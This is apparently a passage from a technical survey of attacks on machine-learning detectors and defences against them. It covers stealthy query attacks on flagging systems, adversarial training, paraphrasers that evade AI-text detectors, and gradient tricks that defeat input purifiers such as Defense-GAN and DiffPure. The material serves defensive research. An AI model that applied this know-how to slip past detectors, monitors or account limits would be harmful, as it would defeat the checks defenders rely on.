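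Attackers can also reduce the number of flagged queries. Many attacks need to find where the verdict changes between a flagged image and a passing one. Repeatedly halving the interval locates that point to one part in 1,000 and takes about ten queries, around half of them flagged. An attacker who instead starts from the passing image and moves towards the other in small steps has only one query flagged, but may need up to 1,000 queries.

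With methods of this kind, Debenedetti and colleagues cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Their version of RayS evaded a commercial detector of sexual images with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original. HopSkipJump was harder to improve, and cutting its flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 took 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) balances the two kinds of query instead of minimising flagged ones alone, and reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

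*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even the few hundred flagged queries left by these stealthier attacks are plenty to alert a defender. A simple calculation supports this. If a service blocks any account with at least three flags in its first 20 submissions, an attacker who gets half of them flagged has a 99.98% chance of being blocked. With a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest user's chance is about 0.1% if errors are independent, but they often aren't, since a student whose style resembles a language model's may be flagged repeatedly. An attacker who avoids flags by sending hundreds of thousands of harmless-looking queries would instead run into a limit on total submissions.

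Hiding the detector's score and returning only a verdict offers less protection than it once did. Without the score, an attacker cannot tell which of two flagged inputs came closer to passing. The first attack that worked from verdicts alone originally needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, but later methods have reduced that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

Query limits do nothing against an attacker who has a private copy of the detector, as Hu and Tan assumed, or who trains entirely on substitutes, as Wu and colleagues did. The limits must also be very strict to stop a network trained first on a substitute, such as McFadden and colleagues', which needed only a few queries per file.

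## Training detectors on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the detector while it is still learning and trains it on the examples that evade it. By contrast, a defender who retrains only after an evasion can respond only to attacks that have already succeeded.

### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

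min over θ:  E[ max over δ in Δ:  L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input with the correct label y, f_θ is the detector and L is its loss. The allowed set Δ contains every change δ that the defender expects an attacker to be able to make. For images, it usually contains every δ that changes no pixel by more than a small amount ε. For malware, it might contain every added feature that leaves the program working.

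One cycle of training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of examples. With the weights fixed, search the allowed set for the change that raises the loss of each example most.
2. Keep the correct labels and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples. Many versions include the unaltered examples too.
3. Take the next batch and search again, now against the updated weights.

The four-feature detector from earlier had weights of (2, −1.5, −3, 2) and a bias of −1. The attacker can add the second feature, the third, or both to the malicious program (1, 0, 0, 1). The loss for malware is −log of the score. This loss is 0.05 with no additions, 0.20 with the second feature, 0.69 with the third and 1.70 with both, so the search returns (1, 1, 1, 1), the version with the highest loss.

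For this vector, the slope of the loss with respect to the bias and each weight is −0.82. A training step of size 0.5 raises them all by 0.41, which gives weights of (2.41, −1.09, −2.59, 2.41) and a bias of −0.59. The altered program's score rises from 0.18 to 0.63, so the detector now flags it.

The harmless backup program with all four features also rises to 0.63. In real training, harmless programs in the batch would pull the weights back down, so the weights would end up somewhere in between. When an attacker can only add features, the worst change always adds every missing feature with a negative weight. Training then pushes those weights towards zero, which makes the detector closer to monotone, but it has a monotone detector's guarantee only if no negative weights remain.

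Many studies skip the repeated search and add a single batch of adversarial examples, created before training, to the data. *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (Apostu, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) calls this static adversarial training. In one study it describes, adversarial traffic cut a neural network's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and replacing 80,000 training examples with such traffic brought it back to about 99%. Static training takes less computation, but it solves the inner problem only for the old detector, and the retrained detector may have a different worst case.

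### Gradient search or generator

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) made the min–max objective standard. Its inner attacker was projected gradient descent, which moves the change back into the allowed set whenever a gradient step takes it outside. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the detector, so a training update with a ten-step search takes roughly eleven times as much computation as one without the search.

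A weak search for adversarial examples takes less compute but can mislead the defender. If the search finds the true maximum of the loss, lowering the loss there also lowers the worst-case loss. If it doesn't, the detector may only learn to defeat that search, for instance by making its score so flat that the gradient gives no direction.

In *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, Lee, Han and Lee (2017) used a neural network instead of a search to find adversarial changes to images. Their generator turns the classifier's gradient for an image into a change to that image, and the classifier trains on both the original and the altered version. The two networks take turns training, as in a GAN. This generator needs one gradient per image, whereas AdvGAN's needs none once trained. Xiao and colleagues suggested that AdvGAN's speed could make adversarial training faster.

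That speed is partly misleading because it assumes a trained generator and a fixed classifier. During adversarial training the classifier changes with every update, so the generator needs further training too, and that time has to be counted. Using a generator saves the most time when it needs only a little adjustment each time, as MalGAN's did.

A generator may also produce less varied attacks than a gradient search, which can start from several random points and find a different weakness for each input. The generator is a single network that has to handle every input, and mode collapse can leave it with a few tricks that work on most of them. The detector then learns to recognise those tricks, as MalGAN's retrained forests may have done. Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) therefore do not accept resistance to one fixed generator as evidence of robustness against attackers who adapt,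 in their systematic review of GAN-based defences, *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*.

Liu and Hsieh (2018) combined the two approaches in *Rob-GAN*, which attacks the discriminator using a gradient search rather than the generator. The generator supplies additional images to train the discriminator. This avoids the risk that the detector learns only one generator's patterns of attack, but loses the speed of a generator-based attack.

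### AdvGAN against hardened classifiers

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on classifiers hardened in three ways. The single-step method trains on examples made with one gradient step, and the ensemble method adds examples made against other networks. The third is the iterative method of Mądry and colleagues. The table shows AdvGAN's success rates on three networks that classify MNIST's handwritten digits and two that classify CIFAR-10's photographs.

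| Adversarial training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 7.2–18.7% | 14.3–16.0% |
| Ensemble | 5.8–13.5% | 13.9–14.3% |
| Iterative | 5.6–12.6% | 20.8–29.5% |

AdvGAN did better than both a single gradient step and a separate optimisation for each image in 14 of the 15 combinations. But the defences removed most of its success. It had fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 networks more than 90% of the time.

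These rates are a poor measure of how well the hardened classifiers would withstand a determined attacker, because Xiao and colleagues trained each generator against the undefended network and then tested its output on the hardened one. They describe this as a weaker threat, in which the attacker does not know about the defence. An attacker who did know would train the generator against the hardened network.

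A result on one MNIST network supports this reading. After hardening, the query-access version of AdvGAN, trained on a substitute, succeeded 10.3% to 12.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% to 7.2% for the full-access version. The full-access generator had probably fitted the undefended network's weaknesses more closely, and hardening removed them.

Iterative training may not be the worst defence, despite the high attack success rates against it on CIFAR-10. It tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, so some of the images counted as successes may be ones the network would have misclassified anyway. Xiao and colleagues do not report the hardened networks' accuracy on unaltered images, so the number of errors caused by the attack is unknown.

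In a public challenge to attack a hardened MNIST classifier, AdvGAN took first place among attacks without access to the model. The widely quoted figure of 92.76% is the classifier's accuracy under this attack, meaning that the classifier misclassified only 7.24% of the digits. When given full access to the published model, AdvGAN was a stronger attack than projected gradient descent. It lowered the classifier's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% under projected gradient descent.

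### AutoRobust: training on edits a program can make

Gradients are a poor guide for altering malware because they often point to feature vectors that no working program has. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, therefore used a learned attacker that can make only feasible edits. Their target was a neural network in a commercial antivirus. The network takes as input a report of what a program did in an isolated test environment, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran.

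Their system, AutoRobust, trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. At each step the attacker chooses whether to add or replace an entry, which of 13 parts of the report to edit, and how to select the new text. It can also use an explanation tool to find the entries that most influence the detector, then replace those. It cannot remove entries, which would require rewriting the malware's source code, or replace calls to Windows functions, which could break the malware. Once the attacker has produced a batch of edited reports, the detector trains on them together with the originals. This process runs for 15 rounds.

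Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested the finished detector by training a new attacker against it from scratch. Reusing the old attacker would have shown only whether the detector could detect the attacks it was trained on.

| Training of the detector | Attack success, up to 1,000 edits | Attack success, up to 2,000 edits | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
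| Gradient-based adversarial | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The average report has about 1,000 entries, so these limits are generous. Gradient-based training barely helped, probably because it trained the detector on reports that no program could produce. The choice of allowed set mattered far more here than the choice to use adversarial training.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a detector resists a set of edits with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker using those edits succeeds with probability 1 − p. The attacker trained in the experiment may be weaker than the best possible one, so its success rate is only a lower bound on the true risk, 1 − p.

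The test was also fairly narrow. All the malware came from three families, chosen because they would show their behaviour without an internet connection. The new attacker could make only the same edits as the old one, whereas an attacker who rewrote the source code could make changes the detector had never trained on. Apart from a proof of concept, the researchers edited the reports rather than the programs. Running every altered program would have taken about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports.

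### PAD: a second detector for altered programs

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, hardened an Android malware detector that uses 10,000 binary features. They added a second network that scores how far an app lies from ordinary ones. If the second score is high and the malware detector passes the app, the system answers "not sure" and leaves the app for further analysis. An attacker now has to keep both scores low, and in training searches for a change that maximises

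F(x′) − λ · ψ(x′)

F is the malware detector's loss on the altered app x′, ψ is the second network's score and λ sets its weight.

The second network is convex by design, so its score curves upwards in every direction. Subtracting enough of it can turn the loss F, which has many peaks, into a function with only one, so that a gradient search cannot get stuck at a minor peak. Li and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the search approaches the worst permitted change.

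The guarantee is weak at practical sizes, though. After T steps with d features, the remaining share of the possible gain is at most exp(−cT/d), where c is no greater than 1. With 100 steps and 10,000 features, this bound is at least 0.99, so the theorem may guarantee no more than 1% of the gain. Measurements on one of the two datasets also showed that the objective still curved the wrong way in some directions. The evidence for PAD is therefore mainly experimental.

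Those experiments used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew about both networks. The table gives the share of malware that each system caught in two collections of apps, Drebin and Malscan.

| Attack | Drebin: undefended | Drebin: PAD | Malscan: undefended | Malscan: PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Repeated mixture of gradient searches | 0.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% | 83.5% |
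| Mimicry, 1 harmless app | 54.9% | 94.2% | 49.3% | 83.7% |
| Mimicry, 10 harmless apps | 21.0% | 81.2% | 17.1% | 59.9% |
| Mimicry, 30 harmless apps | 10.0% | 74.3% | 7.0% | 53.7% |

The mimicry attack needs no gradients. It alters the malware to resemble a harmless app as closely as possible, repeats this with other harmless apps, and submits a version that evades the detector. It was weaker than the gradient attacks against the undefended detector, but it was the strongest attack tested against PAD. PAD was trained on examples found by gradient search, and its second network flags apps unlike ordinary ones, so an attack that imitates ordinary apps gets around both defences.

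Training PAD for ten more passes on the 30-app mimicry attack raised its detection of that attack on Drebin from 74.3% to 83.6%, but worsened its performance on ordinary apps. Weighting adversarial examples more heavily raised detection to 85.3%, but the F1 score on ordinary apps fell from 90.4% to 78.1%.

Even the standard version of PAD raised the false-positive rate from 0.45% to 2.36% on Drebin and from 2.73% to 8.58% on Malscan. The summary figure, an accuracy loss of at most 2.16 percentage points, understates this increase because the hardened detector also missed less malware. At the Drebin rates, an app store that checks 10,000 harmless apps would get 236 false alarms instead of 45. The second network adds to the workload because Li and colleagues set its threshold to flag 5% of ordinary apps in a validation set.

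They also built altered apps from most of the malware in the test sets. PAD matched or outperformed several commercial scanners on these apps, but two scanners did better. The comparison put PAD at a disadvantage because the attacks targeted its features rather than the scanners'. Some altered apps no longer worked. In a sample of 100 from Drebin, 80 of the originals passed an automated test of their behaviour, compared with 65 to 68 of the altered versions.

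### Deepfakes: hardening that does not travel

Image detectors have to cope with images from sources they have not seen. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) measured whether adversarial training helps with this. They trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated faces, and tested them on it and on Celeb-DF, a second collection whose face-swapping method the detectors had not seen.

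The adversarial examples came from three gradient attacks: a single gradient step, projected gradient descent, and FPBA, which also alters an image's frequencies. No attack could change a pixel by more than 9 levels out of 255. These examples made up 20% of the training data. The table shows the share of attacked test images that the detectors misclassified. "Own design" means the attack used a detector with the same network design as the target.

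| Training data | Same collection, own design | Same collection, other design | New collection, own design | New collection, other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Plus projected gradient descent | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Plus all three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Plus all three, made on all five designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

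More varied training examples helped a great deal on the familiar image collection, but all three hardened detectors did slightly worse than the originals on the new one. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the hardened detectors had learned what the attacks looked like in the familiar collection, and that this knowledge did not carry over to other images.

Part of the failure on the new collection occurred because the detectors were much weaker there even without an attack, with an average AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.95 on the familiar collection. The error rates in the table therefore include images that the detectors would have misclassified anyway. Hardening did little harm to performance on unaltered images. It changed AUROC by about 0.01 at most on the familiar collection and raised it to between 0.82 and 0.83 on the new one.

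The 1.1% also calls for caution because Serrano and colleagues made all the test attacks against the original detectors. Even the "own design" column therefore does not show how the hardened detectors perform against an attacker who has access to them. Xiao and colleagues' test of AdvGAN has the same gap. AutoRobust and PAD were tested against attackers with access to the hardened detectors.

Adversarial training protects detectors only partly against attacks left out of the training data. In the easiest setting, detectors trained on two of three attacks misclassified 30% to 36% of images altered with the third, compared with 72% to 99.6% for the original detectors and an average of 1.1% for detectors trained on all three. Training on single gradient steps alone gave particularly poor protection against other attacks. It cut errors on that attack to at most 1.4%, but projected gradient descent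 still fooled four of the five detectors 52% to 72% of the time.

### Network traffic: more detections, more false alarms

In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues trained an intrusion detector on output from a GAN and on examples made with a single gradient step. Their GAN changes only the features of a connection record that they consider alterable. Its discriminator and three conventional classifiers vote on whether each record is malicious, which makes the generator's task harder.

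The detector has two layers. In the first, seven classifiers feed their outputs into an eighth, which makes the first decision. Records it does not flag go to the second layer, an autoencoder trained to compress and rebuild normal traffic, which flags any record it rebuilds badly.

Adversarial training contributed much more than the second layer. On the NSL-KDD records that IDSGAN also used, it raised the two-layer system's detection rate from 77.8% to 93.0%. On UNSW-NB15, a more varied dataset, the rate rose from 86.2% to almost 100%. The finished system caught 87.6% of the GAN-generated attacks on NSL-KDD and 91.2% on UNSW-NB15.

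Soltani and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, but their other figures suggest that these are very high. They give the system's accuracy on unaltered traffic as 77.7% on UNSW-NB15. If it catches practically every attack there, nearly all its errors must be false alarms, and more than a fifth of all records are then harmless ones that it flagged. About 45% of the records in the standard test set are harmless, so the false-positive rate would be around 50%. The same calculation for NSL-KDD gives about 20%. (This assumes that the published accuracy and detection rates describe the same version of the system.)

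A much simpler detector, a nearest-neighbour classifier with no adversarial training, did better overall than the hardened system on UNSW-NB15. Its F1 score on traffic altered by the GAN was 82.0%, compared with 79.8% for the hardened system, and it led by almost 8 points on unaltered traffic. The GAN had not trained against either finished detector, so the results do not show how either would perform against an adaptive attack.

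### RADAR: a paraphraser and a detector

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) trained a paraphraser and a detector of machine-written text together in *RADAR*. A language model writes texts and the paraphraser rewrites them. The paraphraser is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the detector's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the rewrite. The detector then trains on human texts, the original generated texts and the new rewrites. Hu and colleagues found that RADAR detected paraphrased text better than earlier detectors did, including text paraphrased by a model not used in training.

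It is less clear how RADAR compares with today's detectors. Its public version was trained on the output of Vicuna 7B, a small open language model from 2023, and language models have changed a great deal since. The comparisons by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI did not include RADAR. A detector with fixed weights may not keep its advantage, since even the retrained detector in Ren and colleagues' experiment missed about half of the newest disguised sentences.

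### Extra data for rare classes

Many papers that describe a GAN as a defence use it for data augmentation, not adversarial training. Suppose a company has records of 100,000 normal connections and 50 examples of a rare intrusion. A detector that labels every connection normal would be right 99.95% of the time. The company can train a GAN on the 50 examples and add several thousand synthetic ones to the training data.

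A generator trained to imitate known attacks, with no term in its loss for fooling the detector, may produce mostly examples that the detector already classifies correctly. Adding these examples to the training data can help the detector recognise a rare attack, but there is no particular reason to expect it to stop an attacker who is searching for the detector's errors.

The review by Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues now covers 289 publications from January 2021 to June 2026. Augmentation was the main purpose in 44 of them and adversarial hardening in only 21. Another 200 used a GAN mainly as part of the detector itself, for example to flag inputs that the GAN reconstructs poorly.

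The evidence for any of these uses is limited. Of the 231 publications with original experiments, only 13.4% removed a component to see what it contributed, and 6.9% repeated their runs. Almost half of all 289 publications tested their method offline on a single dataset. None showed sustained use in a live system, although companies may use such methods without publishing the results.

Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues also looked at 150 pairs of results that seemed to use the same dataset and measure. They did not calculate an average benefit because the data had not been divided and prepared in the same way in any pair. They also could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports they wanted to read in full, which leaves a large gap in their sample.

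To show that augmentation works, a study has to test the detector on real attacks that are absent from the training data of both the detector and the GAN. It should also compare the GAN with simpler remedies, such as giving rare examples more weight. Near-perfect scores on public datasets are not enough, since Apostu and colleagues note that detectors of denial-of-service attacks often score above 99% on them while such attacks remain very effective in practice.

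### What robustness costs

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, while accuracy under a 20-step gradient search reached 45.8%. AutoRobust and the deepfake detectors lost almost no accuracy by comparison. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest that the additional training may itself have helped their detector, since training on variations of the original data can stop a model from relying on accidental details such as file names.

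Progress is usually measured on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests classifiers with AutoAttack, which combines several searches for changes that cause errors. Each pixel may change by up to 8 levels out of 255, which is barely visible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set a record of about 74% accuracy under this attack, with about 94% on unaltered images.

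Much of the improvement since 2018 came from larger networks and huge numbers of synthetic training images, so generative models now contribute to robustness more by supplying training data than by generating attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from the way accuracy grew with computing power that it would level off near 90%. People did no better in a small test, partly because some of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object.

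The benchmark covers only one allowed set of changes, and a defender has to guess the right set in advance. If the set is too small, it omits changes a real attacker can make, as AutoRobust's omits changes to the source code. The search used in training can also miss attacks within the set, as PAD's gradient searches missed mimicry. A set that is too large makes the detector ignore useful evidence or use capacity on impossible inputs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set can even make a detector more vulnerable to other attacks.

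## Cleaning or flagging inputs with generative models

A defender can put a generative model in front of the detector, either to remove an attacker's changes from each input or to flag suspicious inputs. Unlike adversarial training, this leaves the detector unchanged. Most tests of the cleaning approach have used image classifiers.

### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed replacing each input with the closest image that a GAN can produce. They expected a generator trained on unaltered images to reproduce the content of an image but not the unusual pattern an attacker adds. The method has four steps:

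1. Train a GAN on unaltered images. From then on, the generator G stays fixed.
2. For each incoming image x, pick a random vector z and take L gradient steps that change z to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Repeat this from R random starting points and keep z*, the vector with the smallest error.
4. Give G(z*) to the classifier in place of x.

The restarts matter because a single search often gets stuck at a poor match. With 100 steps on MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 70.4% with one starting point to 99.7% with 20. The number of steps involves a trade-off. The table shows accuracy with ten starting points, on unaltered images and on images altered by a single gradient step computed on a substitute model.

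| Search steps | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

A long search reproduces the image more faithfully, but eventually it starts to reproduce the attacker's pattern too.

The original results looked excellent. Samangouei and colleagues ran three full-access attacks on four MNIST classifiers. Accuracy was between 1.7% and 33.1% without a defence, and between 91.6% and 98.9% with Defense-GAN. Adversarial training on a single type of attack gave accuracies from 1.0% to 90.7%. Defense-GAN did worse on small pictures of clothing, where transferred attacks cut accuracy to between 37% and 59%, although the changes were so large that people also had trouble recognising the clothes. Cleaning one image took about 0.7 seconds.

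### Why hidden gradients looked like robustness

To compute an exact gradient, an attacker has to trace each pixel's effect through all L search steps. Samangouei and colleagues counted this difficulty as a strength. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that it is weak protection, because hiding the gradient stops the usual search from finding adversarial examples but does not remove them.

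Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying an image. The rounding blocks the gradient, as it did in MalGAN, but a large enough change to a pixel still alters the rounded value and possibly the verdict. The attacker can get round this by applying the rounding when computing the verdict but ignoring it when computing the gradient. For a classifier f behind a cleaning step g, this means using

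∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

The approximation works if g changes the image only slightly. Athalye and colleagues call it backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Defences can also hide the gradient by making random choices, and the attacker then averages the gradient over many of them. A third way to hide the gradient is to make the computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

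Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that were said to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the other two used adversarial training. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, in part.

The designers of these defences had mostly tested them with attacks that follow the gradient, and took the failure of those attacks as evidence of robustness. Defense-GAN's own results gave two signs that this evidence was unreliable. The single-step attack lowered MNIST accuracy to between 88% and 94% when computed on a substitute model, but only to between 96% and 99% with full access, although extra knowledge should not make an attacker weaker. An attack with no limit on the size of the change also failed most of the time, even though such an attacker could swap in a picture of a different digit.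 Athalye and colleagues list five such signs, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that a defence can show none of them and still be hiding its gradients.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN in two ways. They first supposed that its search always found the closest image, and looked for an image that the generator could produce, that resembled the original and that the classifier got wrong:

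min over z:  ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

Here ℓ is low when the classifier makes the desired error, and c sets the weight of ℓ. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, because the generator can produce it. The attack always succeeded, with changes less than 1.5 times as large as those needed against an undefended classifier. The generator's range therefore contains adversarial examples, contrary to the idea behind the defence.

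These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, whose imperfect search returned slightly different images. The second attack used BPDA and cut accuracy to 55%. Much of the remaining protection apparently came from errors in the search, so a better search could weaken the defence.

A generator can also clean an input in one pass. Jiang, Qiao and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN*, trained one generator to add adversarial changes and another to remove them. One pass is much faster than a search, but an attacker who has the cleaning network can easily compute its gradient.

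### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models revived the idea. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which partly buries an image in random noise and then lets a diffusion model remove the noise. The noisy version of an input x is

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where ε is random noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. Too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, and too much destroys the content of the image.

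On CIFAR-10's small photographs, DiffPure had 70.6% accuracy under attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8 levels out of 255, compared with 65.2% for the best comparable adversarially trained network. Its accuracy also seemed to depend less on the kind of attack. In another test, where the attack shifted pixels slightly instead of changing their values, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while a network adversarially trained on changes to pixel values kept 4.8%.

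These figures depended on how well the attack could compute the gradient. DiffPure removes noise in many small steps, and storing all of them for an exact gradient takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used an approximation. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) presents an attack that computes the full gradient by saving the image after each step and recomputing the steps one at a time during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the computing time but keeps memory use constant. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three attacks.

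| Test | How the attack computed the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Approximation that saves memory | 70.6% |
| MEFA study | BPDA, which ignores the cleaning step | 86.1% |
| MEFA study | Exactly | 42.8% |

The MEFA study used 510 images and averaged the classifier's output over 50 cleaned copies of each. With one copy per image, accuracy under the exact attack was 45.7%, so the averaging does not explain the drop from 70.6%. On 100 larger photographs from ImageNet, accuracy was 22%, whereas Nie and colleagues had reported 40.9%.

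BPDA, which had defeated most of the 2018 cleaners, barely worked against DiffPure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so ignoring the cleaning step gives the attacker a poor gradient. A researcher who tested DiffPure only with BPDA would have concluded that it was very robust.

Much of DiffPure's remaining robustness comes from its randomness. In the original experiments, a version that removed the noise without further random choices was only 39.9% accurate under attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who knew the random choices in advance and concluded that the purifiers largely fail to remove adversarial changes.

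Randomness protects poorly against repeated attempts, as it does when the detector is chosen at random. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) criticised earlier tests for trying each image only once. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient computations and counted a single success in several tries as a win for the attacker. Accuracy then fell below 17.19%. Because this criterion is stricter, the figure cannot be compared with the 42.8% in the table.

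A defender can clean several copies of an input, classify each one and take a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues found that voting helped against ordinary attacks, but an attack that made smooth changes across broad areas of the image brought accuracy close to zero even with voting. They argue that the denoising network is itself a learned model whose errors an attacker can exploit. An attack that follows the gradient through the whole process can steer that network into producing images that the classifier gets wrong.

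Researchers are still proposing new image purifiers, such as *TARO* (2026), but adversarially trained classifiers remain the stronger choice on CIFAR-10, where the best reach about 74% accuracy under attack. For text, the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that no published adaptive attack has broken the two main diffusion purifiers. Given what happened with images, this probably reflects a lack of testing more than robustness.

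Cleaning suits some detectors better than others. A detector of synthetic images could hardly use it, because cleaning replaces a real photograph with a generator's output. Cleaning is also a problem for malware detectors, because it assumes that the attacker makes small changes, whereas MalGAN could add any number of features.

### Flagging inputs by reconstruction error or discriminator score

A generative model can also flag an input without repairing it. Samangouei and colleagues suggested flagging any image whose reconstruction error, ‖G(z*) − x‖², exceeds a threshold. The method caught large changes well, given enough search steps and restarts, but was less reliable for small ones at low false-positive rates. With a perfect search, it would also miss the images in Athalye and colleagues' first attack, because their reconstruction error would be zero.

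A GAN's discriminator can miss anomalies, such as unusual network traffic, because it does not measure how rare an input is. A company could train a GAN on normal connections, discard the generator and flag connections that the discriminator classifies as fake. However, the optimal discriminator only compares an input's probability in the normal data with its probability in the generator's output. A record that makes up one in a thousand of both the normal and the generated connections scores 0.5, and so does a far more unusual record that makes up one in a billion of each. If the generator were perfect, the discriminator's scores would provide no useful information.

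An attack may also resemble neither the normal data nor the generator's output. Training does not constrain the discriminator's score for such an attack, so the score could be high or low. Reconstruction error is more informative because it is large whenever the generator cannot produce anything similar. With either measure, the method flags what is unusual, including harmless changes such as a newly installed program.

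### Detectors of adversarial examples

Another option is to train a separate model on examples of earlier attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined one such detector, which measures how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours are distributed inside the classifier. Its designers had found it hard to evade, though they had not proposed it as a defence. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without targeting it, by making images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

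Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, built the flagging into an intrusion detector, which classifies records of network connections as normal, attack or adversarial. Alatawi altered malicious records with eight standard attacks, all computed on one neural network, and measured how often other detectors classified the altered records as normal.

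| Detector | Altered records that passed as normal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary models (average of 15) | 56% |
| Ordinary ensembles (three types) | 52–60% |
| Adversarially trained models with three classes (average) | 25% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble with three classes | 3% |

The paper's summary gives 41% as the starting point, but its detailed results give 56%. The final ensemble stopped seven of the eight attacks almost completely and missed 27% of the records altered by the eighth. Combining ordinary models helped very little, probably because they had the same weaknesses.

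The 3% figure is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it. The test records came from the same eight attacks as the training records, and no attack targeted the finished ensemble. A second model identified, with 97% accuracy, which attack had altered a record, so each attack evidently left a recognisable pattern. The ensemble may have learned those patterns rather than what adversarial records have in common. A trained generator, which Alatawi did not test, might leave a different pattern. Alatawi also altered only feature vectors, so some of the altered records may not correspond to any possible traffic.

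The false-alarm rate is also unclear. Alatawi reports an average of 98% correct across the three classes, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 4%. At 4%, the roughly one million normal records in the test set would produce about 40,000 false alarms.

### Having to beat two models at once

A model that flags suspicious inputs is itself a learned detector, with a score and a threshold, so an attacker can train a generator against it. With full access to both models, the attacker only needs to add a term to the loss:

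L = L_adv + λ · L_flag

L_adv measures how far the original detector is from passing the input, L_flag does the same for the flagging model, and λ balances the two. An attacker with query access does not need to know that there are two models, because they can train a substitute model to predict which inputs the whole system accepts.

Adding a second model helps the defender only if inputs that fool one model tend to trigger the other. In the earlier example with four features, the malicious program (1, 0, 0, 1) evaded detection only after the attacker added both missing features. If a second model flags every program with all four features, an attacker who can only add features can no longer get this program through. But the harmless backup program also has all four, so it triggers a false alarm.

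In the neighbour-distance experiment, by contrast, the second model added almost no protection, because images that fooled the classifier with high confidence also passed the second model's check. PAD, the Android malware detector with a second network, resisted attackers who knew about both parts much better. But its main detector was also adversarially trained, so the result doesn't show how much the second network helped.

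Two models that can each reject an input form a single detector, so the limit set by total variation distance also applies to the pair. Combining them can also raise the false alarm rate. If one model flags 1% of harmless inputs and the other flags 5%, together they flag between 5% and 6%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.
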